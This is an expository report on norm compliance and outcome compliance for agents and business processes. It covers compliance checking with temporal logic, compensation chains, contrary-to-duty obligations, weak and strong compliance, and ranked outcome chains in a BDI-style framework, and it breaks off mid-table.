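# Norm compliance and outcome compliance: whether an agent keeps its rules and whether it reaches its goals

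## What it means to comply with a norm and to reach an outcome

Norm compliance and outcome compliance are two standards for judging what an agent does. An agent is norm compliant if it violates none of the norms that apply to it, or if it makes up for any violations in a way the norms allow. It is outcome compliant if it brings about a result it had committed to. Both terms come from computer science research on business processes and normative multi-agent systems (groups of autonomous agents that act under shared rules). Lawyers and philosophers have drawn related distinctions for much longer.

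*Designing for Compliance* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the difference between norm compliance and outcome compliance with a lending library whose rules require every book to be returned by a fixed deadline. The library could make violations impossible by no longer lending books. This policy would comply with the deadline rule but defeat the purpose of having a library.

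The reverse can also happen. Suppose a second library lends to anyone who asks and never chases overdue loans. Readers get their books, so the library serves its purpose even though borrowers keep missing their deadlines. An auditor would fail this library if they checked only due dates, but pass it if they checked only how many readers it serves. If enough books are never returned, the library will eventually have too few to lend, but that depends on how careless the borrowers are and doesn't follow from the definition of a late return.

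### Agents, runs, norms and goals

In this literature, an agent is a system, such as a person, firm or program, that acts in an environment with some autonomy. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) aim to describe an agent that has objectives to achieve and is trying not to violate the norms of its domain. They hold that a model needs three kinds of information: how the agent perceives its environment, which norms regulate the domain, and what the agent's own constraints and objectives are. Keeping the three separate is useful because norms and objectives can change independently. A library, for example, can extend its loan period from two weeks to four without changing its purpose, and it can decide to serve schools as well as private readers without changing the loan period.

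A run is the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. For the library, it might consist of a loan on Monday, a renewal, and a return three weeks later, together with the condition of the shelves and the register after each step. Researchers on business processes call this a trace. *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, by Governatori, defines a trace as an ordered sequence of tasks and events, with a partial description of the environment attached to each step. Governatori notes that the idea applies to any sequence of events with descriptions attached, not only to business processes, and that two traces can pass through different states and end in the same one. A verdict therefore needs the whole run. If one book came back on time and another came back two months late, both are on the shelf at the end of the year, and we need the earlier steps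 to know which was late.

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission that applies to the agent whether or not it serves the agent's goals. The borrower's duty to return the book is an obligation. A ban on taking reference works home is a prohibition, which logicians usually treat as an obligation not to do something. The holder of a permission cannot violate it, so a library that may charge a fine on overdue books does nothing wrong by waiving the fine. Permissions still matter in judging compliance because they mark out what is not forbidden. Some obligations, known as contrary-to-duty obligations, come into force only because the agent has violated another one, such as the borrower's duty to pay a fine after returning the book late. On many accounts, a borrower who pays that fine still counts as compliant.

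A goal is a state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about. "Outcome" is broader and covers any result the agent would accept, possibly ranked against alternatives. For example, a reader who comes for a particular novel and goes home content with another by the same author has missed her goal but reached an acceptable outcome.

Norms and goals are standards for judging a run, not steps in it. In *Declarative Approaches for Compliance by Design*, Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2018) write that obligations and goals in business processes are neither actions nor tasks, and that their only purpose is to determine whether an execution complies and meets the organisation's objectives. They can influence which tasks the organisation includes, but once the run exists, an observer can check it against either the norms or the goals without knowing the other.

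### The belief-desire-intention model

To say that an agent is "trying" to do something, or has "committed itself", presupposes some account of what goes on inside it. The usual account in this field is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, inspired by the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the states of affairs it would like to see, and intentions are the states of affairs it has settled on and is now acting towards. A librarian may want to satisfy two readers who have asked for the same book, believe that the only copy is out on loan, and therefore intend to recall it for the reader who asked first. She still wants to help the second reader but is not acting on that desire.

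Rao and Georgeff (1991) turned Bratman's theory into a formal logic in which possible futures branch like a tree. Their logic gives intention the same status as belief and desire, rather than defining it in terms of them, for example as the strongest desire the agent believes it can satisfy. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out to connect this theory with working software, because the two had developed in parallel with little contact.

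The basic BDI model has no separate component for norms. An agent can believe that a rule exists and desire to keep it, but the rule is then just another belief or desire. Later researchers therefore added obligations as a further component. Governatori and colleagues (2015) argue that an agent needs both beliefs and norms when it deliberates, because ignoring its beliefs is wishful thinking that leads it to plan for things it cannot get, and if it ignores norms, it may get what it wants but then incur sanctions from others.

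In their own system, beliefs and norms filter what the agent would like. An intention is an acceptable outcome that does not conflict with the agent's beliefs about its environment, and a social intention is one that also violates no norm. A social agent is one that does not knowingly commit itself to anything forbidden. It can still break a rule it has never heard of, or break one by accident while carrying out a lawful plan. Being social therefore differs from norm compliance, which depends on what happens in the run rather than on the agent's commitments.

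### The four cases

A run can pass or fail each standard, so there are four possible results. A driver on her way to catch a flight, for example, can obey or break the traffic laws, and either way she can catch or miss the flight.

| Keeps the norms | Reaches the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She stays within the speed limit and catches the flight. |
| Yes | No | She stays within the speed limit and arrives after the gate has closed. |
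| No | Yes | She speeds and catches the flight. |
| No | No | She speeds, a police officer pulls her over, and she misses the flight. |

The top row is joint success, which means reaching the goal and keeping the norms in the same run. If the driver speeds to the airport in March and catches her flight, then keeps to the limit in April and misses her flight, she has reached her goal once and kept the norm once, but neither trip is a joint success.

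The second row covers very different agents. The driver who obeyed the limit and met heavy traffic was trying to reach the airport, and she kept a rule that constrained her. The library that stopped lending also kept its rule and missed its goal, but by vacuous compliance, which means keeping a rule by never entering the situation it governs. The driver could have done the same by staying at home. Both get the same norm verdict, so that verdict alone can't distinguish diligence from avoidance.

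Governatori and colleagues illustrate three of the four cases with an invented eyeglass manufacturer. The firm shapes lenses with a laser and then mounts them on frames. It has two mounting machines, and prefers the newer one because it is more precise, but the older one also works. A new norm then forbids using lasers unless staff wear protective goggles. If the firm has staff, materials and working machines but no goggles, it achieves all its goals but violates the norm. Once it buys goggles, it complies with the norm and achieves its goals. If the newer mounting machine then breaks down, the firm remains goal compliant because the older one still produces finished eyeglasses, which the firm finds acceptable. If the firm has no goggles and both mounting machines are out of order, it is neither norm compliant nor goal compliant.

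The example does not include the remaining case, in which an agent complies with the norm but misses its goal, but the same factory can illustrate it. Suppose the firm responds to the new norm by switching the laser off. It complies fully because it no longer needs goggles, but it can't shape lenses and so produces no eyeglasses. The library that does not lend fails in the same way. The two cases suggest that whenever a norm sets conditions on an activity the agent needs, an agent that gives up the activity will comply with the norm but miss its goal.

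### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary grew out of business process compliance. A business process is a set of related tasks that an organisation carries out to achieve a goal, such as buying supplies or handling a complaint. After corporate scandals such as Enron in the United States and HIH in Australia, regulators imposed new mandates on firms, which began to spend heavily on showing that they met them. *Modeling Control Objectives for Business Process Compliance* (Sadiq, Governatori and Namiri, 2007) describes compliance as ensuring that an organisation's processes, operations and practice accord with a prescribed or agreed set of norms. These norms may come from legislation, industry standards, codes of practice or contracts with business partners.

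Sadiq and colleagues give three reasons for keeping these requirements separate from the description of the process. First, the firm sets its business objectives, while mostly external bodies dictate its control objectives (the paper's term for what the regulations demand), so the two have different owners and arrive at different times. Second, a control objective is a condition that must hold for the firm to comply, whereas a process specification details how the work should proceed. Third, business and control objectives are likely to conflict or overlap in places, which someone can study only if the two are kept separate.

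Their main example is a purchasing process. The firm wants goods ordered, delivered and paid for. To prevent payments to nonexistent suppliers, one control requires one officer to create each purchase request and another to approve it. A single officer who does both jobs may well get the goods delivered sooner, and someone who checked only the deliveries would not notice the broken rule.

Governatori later credited the 2007 paper with defining compliance as a relation between two sets of specifications, one of the regulations and one of the system. The paper's own wording is less sharp, but it describes throughout two specifications that different people write and that must at some point converge. For business processes, the relation holds when the activities that execute the process do not violate the relevant norms. Compliance therefore depends on the norms as well as the process, and a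 process that complied last year can fail to comply this year, with no change to its steps, because the legislature has changed the norms. A doctoral thesis from Griffith University, *Towards a Methodology for Business Process Revision Under Norm and Outcome Compliance* (2014), examines how an organisation can recover compliance after such a change.

None of the early work had a name for the other standard, reaching goals, and Governatori and colleagues explain why in the 2011 chapter. The existing checking methods took a finished process as their input. It seemed reasonable to assume that a process the firm had already designed would achieve its purpose, so the methods checked only whether it broke any rules. The 2011 chapter instead starts from a list of what the organisation can do, what it wants and which norms bind it, and the process must still be derived from that list. Since nobody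 can assume at that stage that the goals can be reached, the chapter introduces "goal compliance" alongside norm compliance and tests for both with the same logical method.

The paper claims to be the first, as far as its authors know, to treat the two kinds of compliance together in this fully declarative way. It acknowledges that related ideas already existed in process verification and in automated planning, which finds sequences of actions that reach a goal. It adds a way to judge a single system on both whether it reaches its goals and whether it complies with its norms, with a verdict for each.

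In 2013 members of the group extended the two notions from firms to agents in general and began to write of "norm and outcome compliance". The word "outcome" fits the theory that Governatori and colleagues set out at length two years later, in which outcome is the basic notion and desires, goals and intentions are special cases. That theory uses "goal" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the outcome an agent prefers among those it would accept. The change from "goal" to "outcome" seems to be mostly in vocabulary, since the 2011 definition already allowed a firm to pass by reaching a second-best goal, and Olivieri and colleagues still wrote of "norm and goal compliant" processes in 2018.

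### Source and role

Governatori and colleagues distinguish norms from goals using what they call the classical definitions in research on agents, in which a norm is an external constraint and a goal is an internal one. This works well for a library or a factory, where the law comes from a legislature and the purpose from the organisation. It is less reliable when both the norm and the goal come from outside, as when a bicycle courier's employer sends her a delivery address and a ban on riding on the pavement, or when people bind themselves to rules that nobody else has made.

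The address and the ban still play different roles in these cases. The address fixes where the ride should end, while the ban limits how she may get there. The ban applies on every stretch of pavement, even where breaking it would save her five minutes, and even after she has lost all hope of arriving on time. In general, neither verdict entails the other, since she could keep off the pavement and fail to deliver the parcel, or deliver it after riding on the pavement.

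A particular norm and goal can still be met in exactly the same cases. If a borrower's only goal is to return her book by the 14th, and that is also the library's deadline, she reaches her goal exactly when she keeps the norm. But this is only because the norm and the goal happen to set the same date. If the library recalls the book for the 7th and she returns it on the 10th, she has reached her goal and broken the norm.

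## How to tell whether an agent has complied with its norms

To see that the borrower in the last example broke the norm, we had to know which obligation applied to her on each date and what she had done by then. Checking any other run requires the same information about each step.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2013) describes how a program called Regorous checks whether an agent has complied with its norms. The program uses two sets for each step n of a run r. State(r, n) contains the facts that hold after that step, and Force(r, n) contains the obligations in force at that step. At each step the program updates the facts, replacing any old fact that a new one contradicts. It then applies the rules to these facts to find which obligations begin at this step, and adds them to the obligations that carry over from the step before. Finally, it works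 out which obligations the agent has fulfilled, which it has violated and which are still pending, and checks whether the agent has compensated for each violation.

When the program determines which obligations are in force, it must also account for permissions, because a permission can cancel a prohibition. For example, if a court order allows a company to collect personal data, the usual ban does not apply to that company, and it violates nothing by collecting the data. A checker that has a record of the company's actions but not of the court order will wrongly report a violation.

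### Three types of obligation

Obligations differ in how long they are in force and in what the agent must do during that time. Governatori illustrates the main types with Australia's 2012 consumer protection code for telecommunications, which sets out how phone companies must handle complaints.

A punctual obligation is in force at a single step. For example, a company must acknowledge a customer's telephone complaint immediately. If an obligation to make p true is in force only at step n, the company violates it when p is not in State(r, n).

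An agent must fulfil an achievement obligation at least once during the interval in which it is in force. For example, a company must acknowledge a customer's emailed complaint within two working days. If p stands for the acknowledgement and the interval runs from step n to step m, the company violates the obligation when p is missing from the state at every step from n to m.

A maintenance obligation is also in force over an interval, from step n to step m, but the agent has to fulfil it at every step. For example, the company must not take action to collect a disputed amount while a complaint about it is unresolved. The company violates this obligation if p (here, "no collection action") is missing from the state at any step in the interval. Maintenance obligations often express prohibitions, as this one does.

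The verdict also depends on whether the agent may fulfil an achievement obligation early. A company can't acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, so the checker looks only at the steps from n onwards. But an Australian law against money laundering requires people to report certain movements of cash at any time before they take place. Governatori calls this kind of obligation preemptive, and the checker also has to look at the steps before n to see whether the agent has fulfilled it.

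The other question is whether an obligation remains in force after it is violated. If the company has not acknowledged an emailed complaint after two working days, it has missed the deadline but must still acknowledge the complaint. Acknowledging it on the fourth day fulfils the obligation but does not undo the earlier violation. Governatori calls such obligations perdurant.

When Governatori translated the complaints section of the code into formal rules, he counted 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones, and he listed 7 prohibitions separately. So most of that section is about getting things done in time. This is one section of one code, and a safety manual would probably contain a much larger share of prohibitions.

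### Norms as temporal-logic formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences of states, and engineers often use it to verify software. Letters such as p and q stand for facts that are true or false at each step. The usual logical symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". LTL adds operators for time:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
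- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- p W q: the same as p U q, except that q may never come, in which case p must hold for ever.

Suppose c means that a complaint arrives, a that the company acknowledges it, and d that the deadline falls at this step. For a single complaint, the three types of obligation then look like this:

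| Type | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(c → a) | Whenever the complaint arrives, the company acknowledges it at the same step. |
| Achievement by a deadline | G(c → (¬d U a)) | Once the complaint arrives, the company acknowledges it, and the deadline does not fall before it does so. |
| Maintenance | G(c → (¬m W s)) | Once the complaint arrives, the company takes no collection action (m) until it has settled the complaint (s). |

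The maintenance formula uses W because the company might never settle the complaint, in which case it must never try to collect the money.

There is some dispute about whether LTL can represent real legal norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) uses a fictional privacy act to argue that it might not be suitable. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but an organisation that has collected it illegally has a defence if it destroys the information before accessing it. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the organisation is permitted to collect personal information. If an organisation with no court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information unread, it has a defence for collecting the personal information, but it never had permission to do so. It therefore broke the ban on collecting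 medical information.

To translate the act into LTL, Governatori needs a way to write "permitted". Logicians often define a permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, and G and F are related in the same way, since G p is equivalent to ¬F ¬p. He therefore tries G for obligations and F for permissions. With this translation, the run just described satisfies every formula, even though the organisation broke the law.

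Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, because "may collect" does not mean "will eventually collect". They describe the compliant and violating runs directly instead. Let C mean that there is a court order, A that the organisation collects personal information, D that it collects medical information, and B that it destroys the personal information:

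| Class of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Compliant after compensation | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

The first formula means that at every step the organisation either has a court order or collects no information. The second means that the organisation collects personal information illegally at least once, destroys it after each such violation, and never collects medical information without an order. Every possible run falls into exactly one of the three classes. The troublesome run is in the third class, because at one step the organisation collects medical information without a court order. Alechina and colleagues add that B would be more accurate as "not read until destroyed", or ¬Read U Destroyed, and that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the data.

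Their reply seems right about judging runs, because LTL can separate the runs that comply from those that don't. But a person had to work out beforehand that the ban on medical information depends on the court order. Governatori also wants a formal language to represent permissions in their own right, which these formulas don't do. Regorous itself works out which obligations are in force, using a logic of rules and exceptions, and then checks the run against them.

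### What an unfinished run can show

An observer often has to judge an agent that is still acting. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts that other researchers had developed for checking software as it runs. A violation is permanent if nothing the agent does later can repair it, and temporary if the agent can still satisfy the norm. Satisfaction is permanent if nothing can undo it, and temporary if the agent may still violate the norm.

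| Norm | Formula | Verdict at the start | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never do p | G ¬p | Temporary satisfaction | Doing p gives permanent violation. |
| Do p at some time | F p | Temporary violation | Doing p gives permanent satisfaction. |
| Do p by deadline d | ¬d U p | Temporary violation | Doing p in time gives permanent satisfaction; missing the deadline gives permanent violation. |
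| Keep p true until e | p W e | Temporary satisfaction | Reaching e gives permanent satisfaction; losing p first gives permanent violation. |
| Answer every request q with p | G(q → F p) | Temporary satisfaction | Nothing settles it while the run can continue. |

Before a run ends, an observer can establish that an agent has violated a prohibition, but not that it will comply throughout. If a driver must never exceed the speed limit, a single instance of speeding shows a violation, but ten years of careful driving do not prove compliance, because she could speed tomorrow. The reverse is true of a requirement to achieve something with no deadline. If she has promised to repay a friend some day, paying the friend back shows that she has complied, but ten years without a payment do not prove a violation, because she could still pay tomorrow.

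If an achievement has a deadline, an observer can eventually confirm or refute it, so lawmakers have good reason to set one. An observer can neither confirm nor refute the norm in the last row of the table, because each unanswered request produces a temporary violation that an answer removes, and another request can always arrive.

The name "temporary violation" is slightly misleading. A company that hasn't replied to an emailed complaint an hour after receiving it has done nothing wrong, although the formula for its obligation is not yet true. Governatori's term, "pending", is closer to how a lawyer would describe this situation.

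These limits apply only while the run can continue. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that every business process eventually ends, even if nobody knows when. Once it ends, temporary verdicts become final, so any prohibition the agent has not broken counts as kept, and any achievement obligation it has not fulfilled counts as violated.

The end of a run also raises a problem for norms about the next step. Suppose a shopkeeper must lock the door in the step after the last customer leaves, and the run ends as the customer leaves. In LTL for finite runs, X p is false at the last step because there is no next step, so the shopkeeper violates the norm. De Giacomo and colleagues also use a "weak next" operator, which requires p only if there is a next step. With this operator, the shopkeeper complies. Whoever writes the norm has to choose between the two operators.

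### Compensating for a violation

Some norms state what the agent must do if it breaks them. Governatori and colleagues give this example:

drive ⇒ ¬damage ⊙ compensate ⊙ foreclosure

A driver must not cause damage to others. If she does, she must compensate the victim. If she fails to compensate the victim, she has an obligation of foreclosure, which roughly means she must give up property to cover the debt. The symbol ⊙ separates the obligations in the chain, and each one after the first comes into force only when the driver violates the one before it.

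The original example has no deadlines. Without one, nobody could say that the driver had failed to compensate, since she might still do so, and the obligation of foreclosure would never begin while the run continued. Suppose, then, that she has 30 days to pay. Here are three possible runs:

| Run | Cause no damage | Compensate within 30 days | Foreclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She drives home without hitting anything. | Kept | Not in force | Not in force | Full compliance |
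| She dents a parked car and pays the owner on day 10. | Violated | Fulfilled | Not in force | Compliance after compensation |
| She dents a parked car, does not pay, and gives up property through foreclosure. | Violated | Violated | Fulfilled | Depends on the definition of compensation |

In the second run, the driver broke a norm, and the payment doesn't change that. She still complies, because the chain allows her to make up for the damage by paying. Governatori describes this outcome as legal but less ideal than never having caused the damage.

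The third run is harder to judge. Under Governatori's recursive definition, an agent has compensated for a violation if it has kept each obligation that the violation triggered or compensated for violating it. The foreclosure compensates for the missed payment, and this in turn compensates for the damage, so the driver complies. Governatori also mentions a stricter definition, under which the agent must keep each triggered obligation. Only paying would then compensate for the damage, so the driver does not comply. Under either definition, she does not comply if she also avoids the foreclosure, because the chain contains no further obligation that could compensate for that.

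Whether an agent has complied can also depend on when it pays. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) considers a customer who cancels an order after closing it and must therefore pay a supplement. One version of the rule accepts a supplement paid before the cancellation, while another requires the customer to pay afterwards. Governatori uses the second kind of rule for a restaurant that must pay a fine if it doesn't display its alcohol licence, so the restaurant can't pay in advance. If it could, the fine would work more like a fee for not displaying the licence.

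### Contrary-to-duty obligations

The obligation to compensate is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it comes into force because the driver has violated another one. Such obligations have caused a lot of trouble for logicians. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, survey the difficulties, and one of their examples is a set of rules for cottages that Prakken and Sergot devised:

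1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.

The rules make sense together, and a cottage owner would know how to follow them. Problems arise when we translate them into standard deontic logic, the traditional logic of obligation. In this logic, O p ("p is obligatory") means that p is true in every ideal world, where everyone does what they should.

Let f mean that there is a fence and w that there is a white fence. We can write the two rules as O ¬f and f → O w. If an owner builds a fence, f is true and O w follows. Every ideal world then has a white fence, and therefore a fence, so O f follows as well. The owner is obliged both to have a fence and not to have one, which standard deontic logic rules out as a contradiction.

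We could instead write the second rule as O(f → w), which means that in every ideal world, any fence is white. This avoids the contradiction, but the rule no longer adds anything. The first rule already ensures that ideal worlds have no fences, so "if there is a fence, it is white" is trivially true in all of them. So is "if there is a fence, it is black", which leaves the owner with no reason in this logic to choose one colour over the other.

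The underlying problem is that standard deontic logic divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones. Once there is a fence, the owner is in a non-ideal world whatever its colour. As *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains, obeying a contrary-to-duty obligation leads to a better situation than disobeying it, but one that is still imperfect. To represent this, we need more than two levels. One solution is to rank the possibilities:

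no fence > white fence > fence of another colour

We can write O(q | p) to mean that q is true in the best worlds in which p is true. The best worlds overall have no fence, so there should be no fence. Among the worlds with a fence, the best have a white one, so O(w | f) is true. The two rules no longer conflict, and the second adds a requirement for when there is a fence.

This still leaves open what to conclude about an owner who has already built a fence. Some logics work out only what she should do given that the fence is there. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that such logics often stop deriving the obligation she violated. When that happens, they no longer represent her violation of the first rule or imply that she should take the fence down. A compliance checker needs this information. Regorous keeps it by going through the run in order and recording each violation at the step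 where it happens.

Stating times explicitly helps in other cases too. If Smith robs Jones and a court later punishes him, the obligation not to rob and the obligation to punish apply at different times. The fence case is harder because the fence exists and has a colour at the same time.

An observer also has to distinguish violations from exceptions. In *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, Libal, Pascucci and colleagues add a third rule to the example, which requires a fence if a dog lives on the land. An owner with a dog and a fence has not violated the ban, because it doesn't apply to her, but a neighbour who builds the same fence without having a dog has. Someone who looks only at the fences can't tell the two cases apart.

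Obeying a contrary-to-duty obligation does not always compensate for the original violation. Libal and colleagues distinguish cases where a repair fully makes up for a violation from cases where the agent still faces a sanction after the repair. The two fence rules don't determine which kind of case a white fence is. If the authorities accept white paint as compensation, the owner of a white fence complies after compensation. Otherwise, she has kept the second rule but her violation of the first remains.

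Governatori makes a related distinction in discussing the privacy act. Logicians usually write contrary-to-duty obligations so that a fact alone triggers them. For example, if an organisation has collected the data, it must destroy it. But this rule would also require an organisation to destroy data that a court order entitled it to collect. Governatori therefore defines a narrower class of compensatory obligations, which begin only when the agent has violated another obligation.

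### Weak and strong compliance

An agent might try to avoid a violation by stopping, instead of making up for one afterwards. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) studies whether stopping should count as compliance. It models an agent that performs exactly one action at each step, under norms that require or forbid actions. If none of the actions the agent would normally choose complies with the norms, it may take any other action that does. If no action complies, the agent stops.

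They call an agent weakly compliant if every step it takes complies with the norms, not counting steps at which it has stopped. Governatori uses the term differently, calling a run "weakly compliant" when the agent has compensated for all its violations. In the 2015 framework, an agent stops whenever it would otherwise break a norm, so every agent weakly complies with every set of norms, and weak compliance can't distinguish one agent from another.

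Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use a robot in a care home to show what is wrong with weak compliance. A patient's family wants the robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, and the doctor wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If the family enters just as the doctor makes her request, the robot can stop and remain weakly compliant. But it has neither left the room nor held the device, so both the family and the doctor would say that it broke their rule.

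Strong compliance avoids this because it is defined over infinite runs, which include the steps at which the agent has stopped. An agent strongly complies if it has at least one run and every step of every run satisfies the norms. Stopping doesn't end the run, so an obligation that the agent has failed to fulfil still counts against it. In this framework, an agent that waits does nothing for one step because the norms allow it, whereas an agent stops because the norms leave it no permissible action.

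Not every agent can strongly comply with every set of norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues trace the failures to three kinds of conflict:

- The norms require an action that the agent cannot perform in its current state.
- One norm requires an action that another forbids.
- The norms require two different actions at the same step.

The care robot faces the third kind of conflict. Its norms are family → X leave and request → X hold, where X means "at the next step". When family and request are both true, the robot must leave and also hold the device at the next step, but it can perform only one action. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent strongly complies if and only if none of its runs reaches a state where every possible next step involves a conflict.

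The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that, in this framework, an agent fails only when it faces contradictory demands. But a failure doesn't always mean that the norms were impossible to keep. The agent looks only one step ahead, because looking further would take more computation, so it may run into a conflict that it could have avoided by planning further ahead. For example, a robot that stayed out of the patient's room might never face the two demands together.

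Some sets of norms are safe for every agent. If the norms only forbid actions, any agent can strongly comply, because it can always wait. Norms that require actions are safe if the agent can perform each action whenever a norm requires it and no two of these norms apply at the same time.

Norms about the order of actions are also safe, but less reassuringly, because an agent can comply with them by never taking the later action. In *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group, a search-and-rescue robot must tell the other searchers that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another. A robot that surveys the first room and then waits there forever strongly complies with this norm, but vacuously, and it searches only one room. To rule this out, we would need a norm that the robot must eventually move on, and we would have to assume that it can move. The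 2015 framework leaves out norms of this kind.

### Processes with many possible runs

Strong compliance covers all of an agent's runs, because an agent may act differently in different circumstances. The same issue arises for business processes. Governatori gives an example with five tasks. The process begins with task A, followed either by C alone or by B and then D and E in either order. It therefore has three possible runs: A, C; A, B, D, E; and A, B, E, D.

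Suppose A is receiving a complaint about a bill, B is investigating it, C is rejecting it, D is telling the customer the result, and E is correcting the bill. If a norm requires the company to tell the customer before correcting the bill, the first two runs comply and the third does not. Governatori says a process fully complies if every run complies and partially complies if at least one does, so this process complies only partially.

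Partial compliance isn't enough for a company that wants to be sure it will not break the rules, because it shows that staff can follow the process lawfully but not that they will. It can still help when a company redesigns a process, since the process already has a lawful run that the company can keep. Here the company could comply fully by requiring D to come before E.

A process can be fully compliant in this sense even if the company violates some norms, because Regorous accepts runs in which the company has compensated for its violations. A restaurant could therefore plan never to display its alcohol licence, pay the fine every time, and still pass if the fine counts as compensation. Anyone who wants to exclude such a plan has to require every run to comply without compensation.

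Governatori tested Regorous with a company that had to follow the new telecommunications code. The code's complaints section was translated into 176 formal rules, and the company's staff helped model its existing processes. The program found several places where the processes did not comply, including some that the company's analysts had not known about. The researchers and the company then changed the processes and added new ones that the code required. The largest model had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and the program checked it in about 40 seconds on a laptop.

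Such a result applies to the company's actual behaviour only if the company follows the model. If software controls the order of the tasks and implements the model faithfully, every real run is one that the program checked. If employees can skip tasks or change their order, they may produce a run that isn't in the model, so the company still has to monitor what they do.

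## How to tell whether an agent has reached its outcomes

A phone company may handle every complaint lawfully and still fail to repair the customer's line. An observer can check whether the line was repaired by looking through the run for a step at which it works. If g stands for the goal, a run r passes when g is in State(r, n) for at least one step n. In LTL, this condition is written F g.

The observer has to know what kind of goal it is checking. Suppose the line works on Tuesday and fails again on Wednesday, just before the company closes the complaint. The run passes because g was true on Tuesday, but the customer has no working phone. The observer should check the last step if the company wanted the line to be working when it closed the complaint, or every step after the repair if it wanted the line to stay working. Governatori and colleagues mention earlier research that distinguishes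 goals to achieve a state, maintain a state or perform an action. They treat these distinctions as separate from their own question of how an agent's beliefs and norms determine what it pursues.

Even with the timing settled, a yes-or-no test for a single state leaves out a lot. Suppose the company also wants to refund the customer for the week she spent without a phone. If the repair and the refund count as one goal, a company that repairs the line but forgets the refund gets the same verdict as one that does neither. Testing them separately would show that the first company reached one of its goals, but not whether it missed the more important one.

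The test also doesn't count second choices. The reader who came for a particular novel and went home content with another by the same author fails, just like a reader who went home with nothing. If we changed her goal to "this novel or another by the same author", she would pass, but we could no longer tell that a reader who got the particular novel did better.

An agent may have a good reason to give up a goal. A driver who hears that the airline has cancelled her flight will probably turn round and go home. She has missed her goal, but it would make no sense to keep driving. To judge her fairly, we need to know what other outcomes she would have accepted and why she gave up her first choice.

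### Ranked chains of acceptable outcomes

In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori and colleagues represent what an agent would accept as a ranked chain. Their main example is Alice, who is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit her friend John. Her second choice is to visit her parents, who live near him, and her third is to watch a film at home. Her preferences form an outcome rule:

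saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

The symbol ⊙ also appears in compensation chains, but here it means that the agent should aim for the next outcome if it can't achieve the previous one. If an outcome appears twice in a chain, only its first appearance counts, so every outcome has a single rank.

The left side of the rule states when the chain applies. Alice can have a different chain for Monday, or two chains that apply at once. In some earlier systems, the designer fixed one ranking in advance for every situation.

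The description also includes belief rules, which describe how the world works, such as "if John is away, Alice can't visit him". Obligation rules describe which norms are in force. All three kinds of rule are defeasible, meaning a rule's conclusion follows unless there is sufficient evidence against it. When two rules have opposite conclusions, a priority between them can settle which one prevails.

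In Governatori and colleagues' system, the designer writes only the chains, and the agent's desires, goals and intentions follow from them. In the usual BDI approach, the designer specifies desires and intentions separately and only then checks whether they are consistent. Governatori and colleagues object that an agent designed this way can have an intention that contradicts its beliefs without anyone noticing until the check.

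### Four attitudes from one chain

An outcome can have up to four different statuses for the agent:

| Attitude | Which outcomes have it |
|---|---|
| Desire | Every outcome on a chain that applies, unless a stronger rule favours its opposite |
| Goal | The preferred desire on the chain |
| Intention | The first outcome on the chain that the agent's beliefs do not rule out |
| Social intention | The first outcome on the chain that neither the agent's beliefs nor its norms rule out |

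Desires can conflict. Suppose Alice has a second rule for when John is ill: don't visit him, but if you do, keep the visit short. If he is ill on a Saturday, both rules apply, so she desires both to visit him and not to. If she hasn't seen him for a long time, she may give the first rule priority. She then loses the desire not to visit, and the second rule gives her the goal of keeping the visit short. If she can't decide between the rules, neither gives her a goal.

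"Goal" here has the narrower meaning of the outcome the agent prefers, even if the agent knows that outcome is unattainable. A goal in the ordinary sense is closest to an intention.

An agent needs a definite reason to move to the next outcome in a chain. The second outcome is an intention only if the agent believes that the first is false or out of reach. Alice can't skip John merely because she isn't sure that he is at home. The second outcome is a social intention only if the agent either believes that the first is out of reach or has an obligation not to bring it about.

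Norms don't affect plain intentions, so an agent can intend something illegal. Governatori and colleagues call an agent realistic if its beliefs override its intentions, and social if its obligations also override its social intentions.

### Alice's Saturday

Suppose first that John is away for the weekend and Alice knows it. All three outcomes are still her desires, and visiting John is still her goal. But she believes that she can't visit him, so visiting him is not an intention. She moves to the next outcome and intends to visit her parents. No norm forbids this, so it is also her social intention.

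Now suppose a court has confined John to his home for a minor crime, and the law forbids visits early in his sentence. Alice knows he is home, and nothing she believes makes a visit impossible. Visiting him is therefore both her goal and her intention, but it is not a social intention because it is illegal. Her social intention is again to visit her parents.

| | John is away | The law forbids visits to John |
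|---|---|---|
| Desires | All three | All three |
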